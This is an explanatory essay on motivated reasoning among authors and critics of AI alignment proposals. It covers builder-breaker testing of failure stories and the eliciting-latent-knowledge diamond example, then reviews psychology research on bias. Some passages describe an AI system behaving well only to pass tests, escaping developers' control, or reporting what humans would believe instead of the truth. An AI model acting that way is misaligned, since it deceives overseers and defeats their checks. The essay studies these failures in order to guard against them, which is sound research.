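# Motivated reasoning by authors of alignment proposals and by their critics

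## How alignment proposals are tested against failure stories

An alignment proposal describes a method for making an AI system do what its developers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Nearly all current proposals concern machine learning, where developers supply examples and a way of scoring the results rather than writing out the system's behaviour rule by rule. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the numbers inside the system until the scores are good. The resulting system does well on the examples, but its developers only partly understand how. An alignment proposal may say which examples to use, who should score the results, or how to check what is going on inside the system.

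A builder puts forward an alignment proposal and defends it. A breaker looks for situations in which the proposal fails and offers a failure story, which is a step-by-step account of how the proposal could lead to a bad outcome. If people accept the story as realistic enough to count against the proposal, it becomes a counterexample. Accepting it takes judgment, and the people judging are often the ones who built or attacked the proposal. Checking whether their wishes, careers and loyalties bias them requires knowing where in the process people exercise judgment.

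### Why argument stands in for experiment

Engineers usually find out whether a design works by building and testing it. Alignment researchers do this with the systems they have, but testing is harder for the systems and situations they care about most. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system where bad behaviour would do limited harm, but they need it to behave well where it has a real opportunity to escape their control. Giving it that opportunity as a test creates the risk the test is meant to assess, and if the system escapes, there may be no second attempt.

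Even in a safe test, people may be unable to tell good outputs from bad ones, and so may reward cheating they failed to notice. They cannot stage some situations, such as how the system will behave once it is much more intelligent. A system with aims of its own might behave well during testing in order to pass. Fewer tests are safe as systems improve, because a system that is good enough at hacking could be dangerous to run behind ordinary computer security.

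Carlsmith still sees value in testing. Researchers can put an AI system through an enormous number of situations, at little expense and changing one variable at a time, which they could never do with a person. People also sometimes get an unprecedented thing right the first time (Carlsmith's example is the moon landing), and most of us feel sure that a close friend would not kill us if given the chance, even though the friend has never had it. Still, researchers have to infer how a system will behave in situations they could not test from how it behaved in the ones they did, and someone has to argue for that inference.

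Some theorists test proposals against failure stories before anyone has written code. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, rejects an algorithm as soon as its researchers can see a plausible story of how it eventually breaks down. This lets them discard most ideas quickly, on paper. They acknowledge that they may miss methods that work only because of some structure in realistic systems, and critics dispute whether the procedure gives counterexamples too much weight. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* lists thought experiments, toy examples and calculations as the theorist's substitutes for real-world data.

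### The guarded diamond

The group's best-known demonstration of the method is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021). The report describes an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system runs it. One part of the system, a predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next. People rate predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly.

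The trouble is that some sequences of actions replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it goes on showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. The predicted video looks perfect. But a predictor that correctly forecasts the false picture must have registered the tampering somewhere in its calculations, and the developers would like to get that information out. So they attach a second output to the predictor, a reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The problem is how to train the reporter to answer honestly. Christiano and colleagues attack it with a game between a builder and a breaker, which has five steps:

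1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. In the opening round, the builder trains it on questions that people can answer with confidence, using scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will go on answering honestly when the scene is too complicated for people to follow.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world with just enough detail to work out what would happen. In this one the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a web of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. The people who label the training scenes reason with a different net.
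3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that world. Suppose the predictor's net has a variable for what occupies each point in space, and the human net has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The reporter the builder wants works out the human variable from the predictor's variables and answers accordingly. Its name is the direct translator.
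4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. This one, the human simulator, uses only the video and the list of actions. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as the answer.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. The builder can demand more detail, point out an inconsistency, or argue that training would find the direct translator after all.

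If the builder's objection holds, the breaker has to come up with another test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new proposal.

The breaker wins the opening round. People know the right answer in every training scene, so an honest reporter, which says what is true, and a human simulator, which says what a person would believe, give the same answers. They get identical scores, so training doesn't favour the honest one. If people mislabel a few scenes, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes. Otherwise, the two reporters differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to detect, which is the one case the developers wanted a reporter for. Christiano and colleagues didn't show that gradient descent would find the human simulator. They wrote that it was not obvious which reporter it would find, and that this was reason enough to look for something better.

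The builder can next have a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching, then take the labels from the operator. Suppose people could think of a hundred software weaknesses in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds no problem. A reporter that simulates the observer would then get the label wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks for all hundred weaknesses, which matches the operator's labels but would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows. In later rounds, the builder gives people AI assistants to improve their understanding, and the breaker counters those proposals too. Christiano and colleagues hoped to finish with either a proposal that works on paper and is ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every proposal they could think of.

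The breaker can count a case as a failure only if the reporter's answer is plainly wrong, on a question that the system understands and whose true answer is present in the predictor's calculations. A case where someone steals the diamond and leaves a fake qualifies, but one where someone replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years does not, because people might disagree about whether that is theft.

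### How realistic a story has to be

Whether the builder can fairly dismiss a failure story as implausible depends on how realistic a story must be to count, and often nobody states that standard. Christiano comes close to stating one in the comments under *My research methodology* (2021). Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to go back to looking for a new algorithm. Shah had in mind iterated amplification, a proposal of Christiano's that Christiano had become less hopeful about after 2017. Christiano answered that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", meaning that even an unlikely story counts unless it contradicts something known about the world or about machine learning.

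Adding detail to a failure story can reveal contradictions in it. Christiano gives an example from his work on imitative generalization, a proposal in which people search, with AI help, for a model of the world that they can understand and that also predicts the data well. In his failure story, the AI learns to simulate the world atom by atom, and people cannot find the things they care about among the atoms. This story turned out to be contradictory, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But the same difficulty arose in a less extreme version, in which the AI reasons roughly about some things and still uses concepts that are foreign to people. He kept that version as something that could probably happen.

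Testing a proposal against failure stories is a form of the worst-case standard, which requires a proposal to work in every situation that cannot be ruled out, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues defend the standard because they worry that a method that works on systems of human ability might break down soon afterwards, leaving no time to find a replacement. The standard also has a practical advantage, since thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice.

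*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that cryptographers work in a similar spirit. They assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't believe this is usually true, but a method that survives the assumption will also work when nobody is listening. The essay separates this reason for pessimism from two others, and the difference matters when a builder complains that a story is far-fetched. If an adversary is searching for ways to do harm, the rarity of harmful actions offers little protection, because the adversary will look for them. If the fear is only that gradient descent will happen to produce a bad system, rarity matters a great deal, because the risk depends on how common bad systems are among those it might produce. A breaker who assumes an adversary when the only danger is chance holds the builder to too high a standard. The essay's author wrote it after noticing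 a mistake of this sort in their own thinking the day before.

Another reader of Christiano's essay suggested a ladder of five standards, each harder to satisfy than the one before:

1. Naive alignment: researchers stop once they can tell a story about how the proposal works.
2. Typical-case alignment: they stop if they have tried hard to think of failures and failure still doesn't look like the most likely outcome.
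3. Worst-case alignment: they stop if they have tried hard and cannot think of any plausible failure.
4. Ordinary paranoia: they stop only if they cannot think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset, a phrase from computer security: they also want a written argument that the proposal will not fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

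The commenter classed Christiano's standard as worst-case alignment, and expected many AI companies to settle for the naive standard and the better ones to settle for the typical-case standard. Christiano replied that worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia were not very different. He said he saw no need for a firm line between them as long as the most plausible remaining failure kept getting less plausible.

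Whether the breaker wins in the diamond example depends on which of these standards is applied, so two people can agree on the facts of the example and still disagree about the result. The builder's opening proposal easily passes the naive standard, because the predictor already contains the information and putting it into words may well be the most natural way to answer. Under the typical-case standard, the result depends on how likely gradient descent is to settle on the human simulator, which Christiano and colleagues left open. The proposal fails the worst-case standard.

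### Where personal judgment enters

Christiano concedes that much less depends on the person judging in ordinary algorithm design. If a sorting method has to order *n* items using fewer than 2*n* log₂ *n* comparisons, a list as short as 4, 2, 1, 3 may show that it fails, and anyone can check by counting. A theorist can completely specify a list or a network, but not a story about the world, because too much is going on in it. Researchers therefore have to use their own judgment to decide whether a story is realistic, when to stop searching for stories, and how many similar stories a single example represents.

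A footnote in the diamond report shows that whether a failure story counts can depend on how realistic it is. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers every question correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana". They were writing in 2021, so this reporter would have fitted all the training data that anyone could have collected. A researcher committed to ordinary paranoia would have to count it as a failure story, because it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, which is the defence they give a few pages later for the Bayes-net test case. They leave it out because they think realistic regularization (techniques that steer training away from needlessly complicated solutions) would rule it out.

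The exclusion looks right. A special rule for 2022 adds complexity without improving performance in training, whereas simulating a person is in some sense the correct way to reproduce labels that people wrote. But the human simulator fits the training data no better than the banana reporter. The report rules out the banana reporter and keeps the human simulator because of a belief about which solutions gradient descent tends to find, and at that point in the report the belief is an opinion. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* acknowledges that discarding an algorithm because of a story takes a lot of judgment about what counts as plausible.

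Adding detail to a failure story helps only up to a point, because a system may have a billion adjustable numbers and the person telling it can't specify each one. Christiano questions a story a limited number of times and, if it still holds up, admits that it seems plausible enough. He may also add an assumption about the world and discard every story that violates it, so someone has to choose the assumptions too.

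Deciding when to stop searching also takes judgment. The diamond report aims for a training method for which its authors can think of no counterexample "despite trying hard", but it doesn't define how hard. A reader pressed Christiano on the difference between not finding a failure story and there being none. He thought the distinction wouldn't matter until some proposal had no known failure story, which he considered a distant prospect. Even then, he expected only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, not anything like a proof of safety. How much evidence those years would provide depends on who was looking and how well. For day-to-day work, *How to do theoretical research* suggests starting to worry after about three days on any one step, such as hunting for counterexamples, without moving on to another.

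Christiano and colleagues leave most details of a proposal blank because they want a counterexample that defeats a whole family of methods however the details turn out. They acknowledge that no real system will reason purely with a Bayes net. The test case still matters because they tried other simple ones and found that similar counterexamples applied, and because they expect a messier predictor to make honesty harder to train, if anything. A builder who doubts either point can treat the human simulator as a single defect and patch it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives a reason to consider even unlikely failures, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data and poisoning it. There may be a hundred others about as plausible, and together they deserve some people's attention.

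A failure story can also be so general that it fits every possible alignment proposal. Shah offered Christiano a template in which developers fail to think of some circumstance when training a system, the system learns a rule that works everywhere except in that circumstance, and the circumstance then arises. Nothing known about the world contradicts this story. Christiano said that he starts from roughly that story, but then wants to know why this particular rule and circumstance would get people killed. Shah did not feel able to apply the method without sharing Christiano's sense of when that question had been answered, and Christiano agreed that answering it involves discretion.

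## What motivated reasoning is and how it differs from honest disagreement

Shah and Christiano judged failure stories differently, but there was no sign in their exchange that either wanted anything except the right answer. By contrast, a builder who has spent two years on a proposal would like a breaker's story about how it fails to be unrealistic, and may come to find it unrealistic partly for that reason. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, an unintended bias in judgment towards a conclusion that the reasoner wants for reasons other than its truth.

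Much of the later work starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by the social psychologist Kunda. It defines a motive as any wish or preference about how a piece of reasoning turns out. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. People can have both goals at once, and someone who proposes an alignment method usually does, since a proposal that fails without anyone noticing is useless.

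Accuracy goals change how people think. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to others considered more alternatives and gave less weight to first impressions, but only if they had this expectation before they saw the information. But wanting to be right doesn't give people a method they lack. In one experiment, the extra thought made judgments worse because people used irrelevant details.

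Directional goals work within limits. According to Kunda, people try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They search their memories for support without noticing that they would have recalled different memories if they had wanted a different conclusion. Two studies led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. The first group recalled more memories of being introverted in one study, and recalled them faster in the other. But in a related experiment, people who were already extraverted still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever trait they had heard was desirable. By the same logic, a builder with a hopeless proposal will usually see that it is hopeless. A doubtful proposal leaves more room for motivated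 reasoning, and the worst-case standard, under which even an unlikely story counts, leaves a lot of room to argue about what is "plausible".

### How a wish gets into the reasoning

According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "Can I believe this?" of a claim they welcome and "Must I believe this?" of one they don't. The first question is easy to answer yes because some supporting evidence is nearly always available, and the second is easy to answer no because nearly all evidence has some flaw. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, report that people even endorse these standards when someone asks them outright how to settle a factual question, choosing a version of "must" if they want to reject the claim and a version of "can" if they want to accept it.

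Both strict and loose standards of proof can be reasonable, as when courts use a strict one in criminal trials and a looser one in civil trials. Reasoning is biased when someone picks the standard based on the conclusion they want to reach.

Motivated reasoning can lead people to hold arguments they dislike to a stricter standard, which takes more time. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (Seth Herd, 2026) describes an experiment by Taber and Lodge in which people rated political arguments after being told to set their feelings aside. The participants with the strongest beliefs and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. They used most of the extra time to argue against them, listing on average six or more hostile thoughts for each argument and about half a thought in its favour.

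A person can therefore reason correctly at every step and still reach a biased answer by stopping when they like the result. A builder who looks for counterexamples for an afternoon and finds none has made no logical mistake, and neither has a breaker who looks for a month and finds one. Their findings depend on how long they searched, which readers seldom know.

### Confirmation bias, advocacy and plain error

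Motivated reasoning is easy to confuse with confirmation bias, which means favouring what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. A pessimist about AI who discounts good news may be miserable about the conclusion and still show confirmation bias. The difference is easier to see with the standard rule for changing one's mind, named after Thomas Bayes:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

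The prior odds are what a person believed before the new evidence, written as odds, so a 60% belief is 1.5 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are what the person should believe afterwards. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, distinguishes confirmation bias from motivated reasoning by what determines the likelihood ratio. In good reasoning, only considerations that bear on the truth of the claim determine it. In confirmation bias, the person's existing belief affects the ratio, so evidence looks strong because it agrees with what the person already thought. In motivated reasoning, a wish or a loyalty affects the ratio instead.

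The two often occur together, since the loyalty may have produced the belief. New questions can separate them. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, points out that people with no prior opinion on an issue have nothing to confirm, yet their loyalties can still divide them. For example, a builder who hears a new kind of failure story about a week-old proposal has no settled view of the story but wants it to be wrong.

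Motivated reasoning also differs from deliberate advocacy, in which the advocate knows they are being selective. A defence lawyer leaves out awkward evidence on purpose and may privately think the client guilty, whereas a motivated reasoner believes their own conclusion. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an essay on an online forum, gives the example of someone playing a computer game at ten at night who decides, with no one else to persuade, that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour less sleep won't matter. A paper that presents a proposal in its best light is poor evidence of which of the two its author is doing, since the author may be fooling themselves or may just know what reviewers like.

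People can reason badly without wanting a particular conclusion. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number could break the rule. Only about one person in five gets it right. The usual mistakes are to turn over the 4, which can't refute the rule, and to leave the 7 alone. Motivation can't explain these mistakes, because nobody cares whether vowels go with even numbers.

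### Two honest researchers and one failure story

People with different starting beliefs should disagree about the same evidence, at least for a while. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, have no stake in the proposal and are estimating the chance that training would produce the human simulator, the reporter that says what a person would believe instead of what is true. Ana puts the chance at 60% because she has spent years watching AI systems find shortcuts that their developers never intended. Ben has mostly worked on systems that learned what he meant them to learn, so he puts it at 10%.

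Someone then runs a small experiment in which a reporter learns to copy its labellers' mistakes. Ana and Ben agree that this result is three times as probable if the story is right as if it is wrong. Ana's odds go from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of 82%, and Ben's go from 1/9 to 1/3, a probability of 25%. If a story must be more likely than not to count as a counterexample, this one counts for Ana but not for Ben, even though they read the same result, gave it the same weight and followed the same rule. Under Christiano's worst-case standard, both would count it. Two more results of the same strength would take Ana to 98% and Ben to 75%, so with enough shared evidence their estimates eventually converge.

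Cleo has had the same experience as Ana and would also say 60% if she had no stake. But the proposal is hers and she wants the story to be false, which divides her odds by 13.5, so she says 10%. She says 25% after the first experiment, 50% after the second, and 75% after the third. Ben gave the same numbers, so nobody who watched the two of them respond to the experiments could tell which one was biased.

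The political scientist Andrew Little proved a general version of this, first in a preprint, *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, and then in a 2025 article. In the simple case of Cleo, write *w* for the factor by which the wish multiplies the odds. Then

posterior odds = *w* × likelihood ratio × prior odds = likelihood ratio × (*w* × prior odds)

The right-hand side describes someone who has no preferred answer and whose prior odds were *w* times as large. Little calls this person the "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" and shows that every motivated reasoner has one, in a natural model of people who care both about being accurate and about what the answer is. The two hold identical beliefs whatever evidence they see, even when there are several questions at once or the evidence arrives over time.

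The usual way of accusing someone of bias therefore fails. An observer can rarely see a wish directly and has to rely on a proxy, such as a person's political party or, in alignment, whose proposal it is. If builders as a group are less impressed by failure stories than breakers are, the wish may be responsible, or people who already thought such proposals promising may have become builders. Little also concludes that being able to explain someone's behaviour by honest priors is no evidence that they lack a motive, which builders may find less comfortable.

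Asking Cleo for her prior doesn't help, because she will report the 10% that her wish has already produced. Even knowing her true prior might not be enough, because judging whether someone changed their mind correctly also requires the right likelihood ratio for the evidence, as Little and Nunnari (2025) note in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* Real political information seldom comes with a likelihood ratio, and neither do failure stories.

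### Experiments that separate wishes from starting beliefs

Little's result applies when researchers only observe people. An experimenter can do better by randomly assigning people a reason to want one answer or another. The groups then start with the same beliefs on average, so any difference between them has to come from what the experimenter did.

Dawson and colleagues did this with Wason's puzzle. In their first study, 44 students at Cornell University filled in a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, worded so that nearly everyone scored clearly high or clearly low. The experimenter then told some of them that scientists suspected a link between high scores and early death, and told the others the same about low scores. The students had to test the rule that everyone with the supposedly deadly score in a group of monks and rabbis had died early. Each of four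 cards showed one man's score or whether he had died early, and the students chose two to turn over. Forty-six percent of the students whose own score was supposedly deadly chose correctly, compared with 10% of the rest.

In the second study, 80 students could turn over as many cards as they liked, and the stereotypes were ones the students had suggested, such as "all women are bad drivers". Of the 31 students given a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% chose correctly, compared with 16% of the other 49.

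These are large differences from small samples. In the first study, eleven of 24 students were correct in one group and two of 20 in the other. That study is still the more convincing, because the students probably had no prior opinions about emotional scores and lifespan. In the second, a woman who drives well has good evidence against the rule, and people generally do better at Wason's puzzle when they already suspect that the rule is false. Dawson and colleagues showed that familiarity with the stereotype was not the explanation, since students did no better on flattering stereotypes about their own group, but this doesn't rule out well-founded disbelief. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along*, a later variant with political claims, found a less consistent effect, which depended jointly on the participant's ideology, which candidate the claim favoured, and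 whether the participant answered just before or just after the 2012 US presidential election.

In Dawson and colleagues' studies, students who wanted the rule to be false were right more often than students without that motive, because they looked at the one card most people ignore. Motivated reasoning describes how someone reaches a conclusion, and the conclusion may still be correct. Showing that a breaker badly wanted a proposal to fail therefore doesn't show that the failure story is wrong.

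Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, used a design closer to the work of judging research. In four experiments with 4,010 participants in total, people rated the methods of a politically relevant scientific study, some before learning its findings and others afterwards. People who don't know the findings can't favour them, so their ratings serve as a benchmark for people with the same politics who do know them. The ratings of those who knew the findings differed from the benchmark in the direction of their politics. Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, a dissertation on experiments of the same design and total size, adds that people mostly marked down unwelcome studies and did much less to mark up welcome ones.

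A surprising result can be a fair reason to lower the rating of a study's method. If a study finds that water runs uphill, it is sensible to conclude that something was wrong with the method, even if it looked fine beforehand. Celniker and Ditto therefore measured what participants expected separately from what they preferred, and found that each shifted the ratings independently. Some of the effect of expectations can be defended as good sense, but the effect of preferences is much harder to excuse.

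Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) created the loyalty they studied. As Herd describes the experiment, they gave people a personality test, falsely told them that their results matched some national character, and randomly assigned them to "team France" or a similar team. Members of different teams therefore had no reason to start with different beliefs, but the assignment still affected how they judged possible misinformation. Herd calls the effects small but highly significant, meaning they are unlikely to be due to chance. An attachment formed a few minutes earlier is very weak, and we can't tell from the experiment how much a stronger one would do.

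Little and Nunnari used the order of information as their test. Someone who reasons by Bayes' rule should end up in the same place whichever of two facts comes first. A partisan who learns that their own party backs a policy, and only then reads the arguments, has a chance to read them with a slant. One who reads the arguments first does not. Participants judged real US ballot propositions, and an endorsement from their own party moved their voting intentions more than twice as much as an argument in favour did. Many people would call that bias. But it mattered no more when it came first, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial difference. The participants may simply have trusted their party's judgment. (Order did matter in a second experiment, where participants had to argue for a side that the experimenters had picked for them.)

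Little and Nunnari describe another design that avoids the problem of priors. The experimenter asks a person to guess a number, choosing a value they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, and then gives them a message that the true number is higher, or that it is lower. Since the person thinks both messages are equally likely to be true, they have no honest reason to trust one more than the other. People still trust the message more when it moves them towards what they would like to believe.

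So wanting a particular conclusion to be true does affect judgment, and honest priors can't explain all of the effect. It is much less clear how much ordinary disagreement the effect accounts for. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still treats the role of prior beliefs as an open question. None of these experiments had people judge a technical argument in their own field.

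### An estimate for alignment theory

Herd's essay is the most direct attempt to apply this research to alignment. Herd studied the brain basis of bias for a US intelligence research programme from 2011 to 2014 and moved to alignment in 2022. Herd takes no side in the essay on how dangerous AI is, and thinks motivated reasoning could push people towards optimism, because they want a bright future to look forward to, or towards pessimism, because they want to see themselves as willing to face doom. Herd also admits that motivated reasoning delayed the essay, because the fear of writing it badly made the subject unpleasant to think about.

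The central claim is that small biases compound. Someone thinking about a hard question chooses how to frame it, selects evidence, evaluates it and remembers some of it later. They also rely on other people, who have been through the same four stages with biases of their own. Herd gives each of the eight stages a factor by which it inflates the odds of the favoured conclusion, and multiplies them. These are the factors for a "typical thinker":

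| Stage | Factor | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.25 | Guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.9 | Meta-analysis of which articles people choose to read |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | Herd's conversion of studies in which people rate arguments |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | Memory studies, with effects from about 10% down to none, and some reversed |
| Other people's framing | 1.25 | Guess, copied from the first row |
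| Other people's selection | 2 | Guess |
| Other people's evaluation | 1.12 | Guess, after some reading on how people treat trusted sources |
| Other people's memory | 1.1 | Guess |

The product is 9.01. Herd then applies a correlation of 0.7, also a guess, because the biases won't all push the same way. Herd describes this step as multiplying the total by 0.7, which would give 6.3, but the 6.6 in the table comes from shrinking only the part above 1 (1 + 0.7 × 8.01 = 6.61). A person who should be at 50% then ends up at 6.61 / 7.61, or 87%. (Herd has 0.86, apparently because the spreadsheet cuts off digits instead of rounding.) Applying the 0.7 to the logarithm of each factor would arguably make more sense, since the logarithms add where the factors multiply. That gives 4.7, or 82%, so the choice of formula makes little difference.

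If the figure were right, a builder and a breaker who were both typical thinkers could read a failure story that deserved even odds and give it probabilities of 13% and 87%. But Herd modelled the typical thinker on the average participant in a psychology study. For Herd's caricature of the average scientist, who reads both sides but is attached to a favourite framing, the figure is 2.3 after adjustment, which would turn even odds into 70%. Multiplying only the three factors with some measurement behind them gives the same result. Herd's estimate for "very careful" people is 58%.

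Even the factors that have been measured are not the quantities the table needs. The 1.9 is an odds ratio for choosing a friendly article over an unfriendly one, and how far that moves a belief depends on how much a person reads. If each friendly article multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each unfriendly one divides them by 1.5, a person who reads two friendly articles for every unfriendly one will have raised the odds by a factor of 1.5 after three articles and about 58 after thirty. The selection is equally lopsided in both cases, and a reader who remembered picking the articles could discount for it. Yet the two selection rows account for most of Herd's total, which falls from 9 to 2.4 without them.

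The assumption that the stages multiply is also doubtful. Likelihood ratios multiply when they come from separate pieces of evidence, but Herd's stages all act on the same evidence. A person who has avoided the unfriendly articles has fewer of them left to misjudge or forget, and Celniker found most of the bias in the misjudging of unfriendly evidence. The stages also overlap in the data. Taber and Lodge's participants evaluated unwelcome arguments by recalling counterarguments, so a measured bias in evaluation already includes some bias in memory and selection. Multiplying also sets no limit on the total. If evaluation is split into judging the method and judging the relevance, each with a factor of 1.12, the total goes up although nobody has become more biased. Kunda's evidence suggests there is a limit, because people give up the conclusion they prefer when they can't construct a respectable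 case for it.

Other considerations suggest a higher total. A belief distorted at an early stage becomes the starting point for the next, and people who defer to one another can count the same opinion several times. Herd suspects that this deference has a large effect but left it out because there was no basis for putting a number on it. The true total could be higher or lower than 9.

Herd offers a rough check against opinion polls, such as one showing a 57-point gap between Republicans and Democrats on whether the 2020 US election was stolen. Gaps that size must have a large cause, but Little showed that a gap between two groups isn't enough to distinguish motives from priors. These gaps also reflect what each group's news sources report.

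The essay is more persuasive on framing, which it supports with an example from the field but no data. Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by listing six things that must all happen first, and got about 5%, later revised to 10%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists three broad conditions that must all hold for things to go well, and puts the risk above 90%. Some of that difference could come from the form of the list. With made-up numbers, six steps towards disaster at 60% each give a 5% risk, while three conditions for success at 45% each give a 91% risk. A person who was moderately unsure about every item could reach either answer and would feel that the arithmetic had proved it. Herd's own estimate has the same weakness, because it multiplies eight uncertain numbers that are all above 1. The 87% is only an illustration, though it is reasonable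 to conclude from it that several modest biases in one direction can add up to a large one.

### Whether expertise protects

For some years, the best-known finding about reasoning ability and motivated reasoning was that better reasoners are more prone to it. Kahan (2013) reported that people who scored highest on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures the habit of checking an intuitive answer before giving it, were the most likely to show ideologically motivated reasoning. A plausible explanation was that better reasoners are better at finding reasons for what they would like to think. The finding is relevant to alignment researchers, who tend to be clever, numerate and familiar with the literature on bias, and who might hope that these traits make them less prone to motivated reasoning.

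The finding has not held up well. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) compared people's final beliefs with those that an unbiased use of Bayes' rule would have produced. They found little evidence that analytic thinking increased political bias, and consistent evidence that more analytic people ended up closer to the unbiased answer. McKenna and Dunning (2024) ran three studies in which 2,799 participants interpreted numerical results about gun control. In the first two, people reached the right conclusion more often when it suited their politics. McKenna and Dunning had set out to test whether people with more statistical expertise show more of this bias, but they came to a different explanation of it.

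Stanovich and colleagues (2013) found that "myside bias", the tendency to evaluate and produce arguments in favour of one's own side, has very little relation to intelligence. Herd likewise concludes from the literature that knowledge, intelligence and skill don't usually reduce the bias, and that claims that they increase it have failed to replicate. Taber and Lodge did find that their most knowledgeable participants were the most hostile to unwelcome arguments, but those participants also had the strongest beliefs, which may fully explain the result.

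Most of these studies measured general ability or political knowledge, and long experience in a technical field might have a different effect. Herd cites a joint paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had started from opposite views of expert intuition. They agreed that it becomes reliable when the field has stable regularities, the expert has had enough practice with them, and feedback is quick and clear. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not. A theorist who judges whether gradient descent would produce a human simulator in some future system gets almost no quick, clear feedback. Such feedback is easier to get on narrower questions. If the story implies that a small system trained today will copy its labellers' mistakes, someone can train one and check, and a researcher who has been wrong about such things twenty times has had some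 chance to learn from it.

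## Attachment to one's own proposal

A builder who calls a failure story contrived is defending something they made, which is a common reason for not taking the builder's word for it. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Authors value what they have made more than it deserves.
2. Whether a failure story is realistic is partly a matter of discretion.
3. Therefore, authors will call too many failure stories contrived.

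An author's attachment to a proposal is not enough to establish bias, because people can be fond of something and still see its flaws. The attachment must also affect the author's judgment of what could go wrong. The right benchmark for that judgment would be the verdict of someone who understands the proposal as well as its author but has no attachment to it. Few such people exist, because most of those who understand a proposal that well have worked on it.

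### What people think of their own work

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA effect*, measured how much more people will pay for things they put together themselves. In one experiment, participants who assembled a plain storage box bid 78 cents for it on average, while those who only inspected an assembled box bid 48 cents. In another, participants bid 23 cents for paper cranes and frogs they had folded themselves. People who hadn't folded them bid 5 cents for the same objects, and 27 cents for ones that experts had made.

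Someone who pays extra for a paper crane they folded may just like having it, which isn't a mistake. But the people who folded the cranes also expected others to value them as highly, and others didn't. The effect depended on finishing the work. Participants who finished assembling a box bid $1.46 for it, while those who stopped before the last steps bid 59 cents. Most alignment proposals are unfinished, so the effect might be weaker for them, though a theorist may feel that a proposal is complete long before anyone could build it.

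Evidence from machine learning is more directly relevant to alignment proposals. Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions and Peer-review Decisions?*, asked people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, how likely their papers were to be accepted. The median answer was 70%, but the conference accepted only about 25% of submissions. Reviewers are erratic, but that doesn't explain the gap, since it alone would make authors too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. The survey can't separate fondness for one's own paper from general overconfidence. Still, it shows that researchers in a neighbouring field greatly overestimated their own papers' chances.

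### Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy

People who develop a psychotherapy often also run the trials that compare it with its rivals. Reviewers call a researcher's attachment to a therapy "researcher allegiance" and infer it from signs such as whether the researcher invented the therapy or argues for it in the paper's introduction. In *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, Munder and colleagues (2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and results that favoured the researcher's therapy, so allegiance accounted for about 7% of the variation in results. A well-known 1999 estimate by Luborsky and colleagues was 0.85, or 72%. Munder and colleagues also found that the correlation was stronger in meta-analyses by people who already believed that allegiance biases research.

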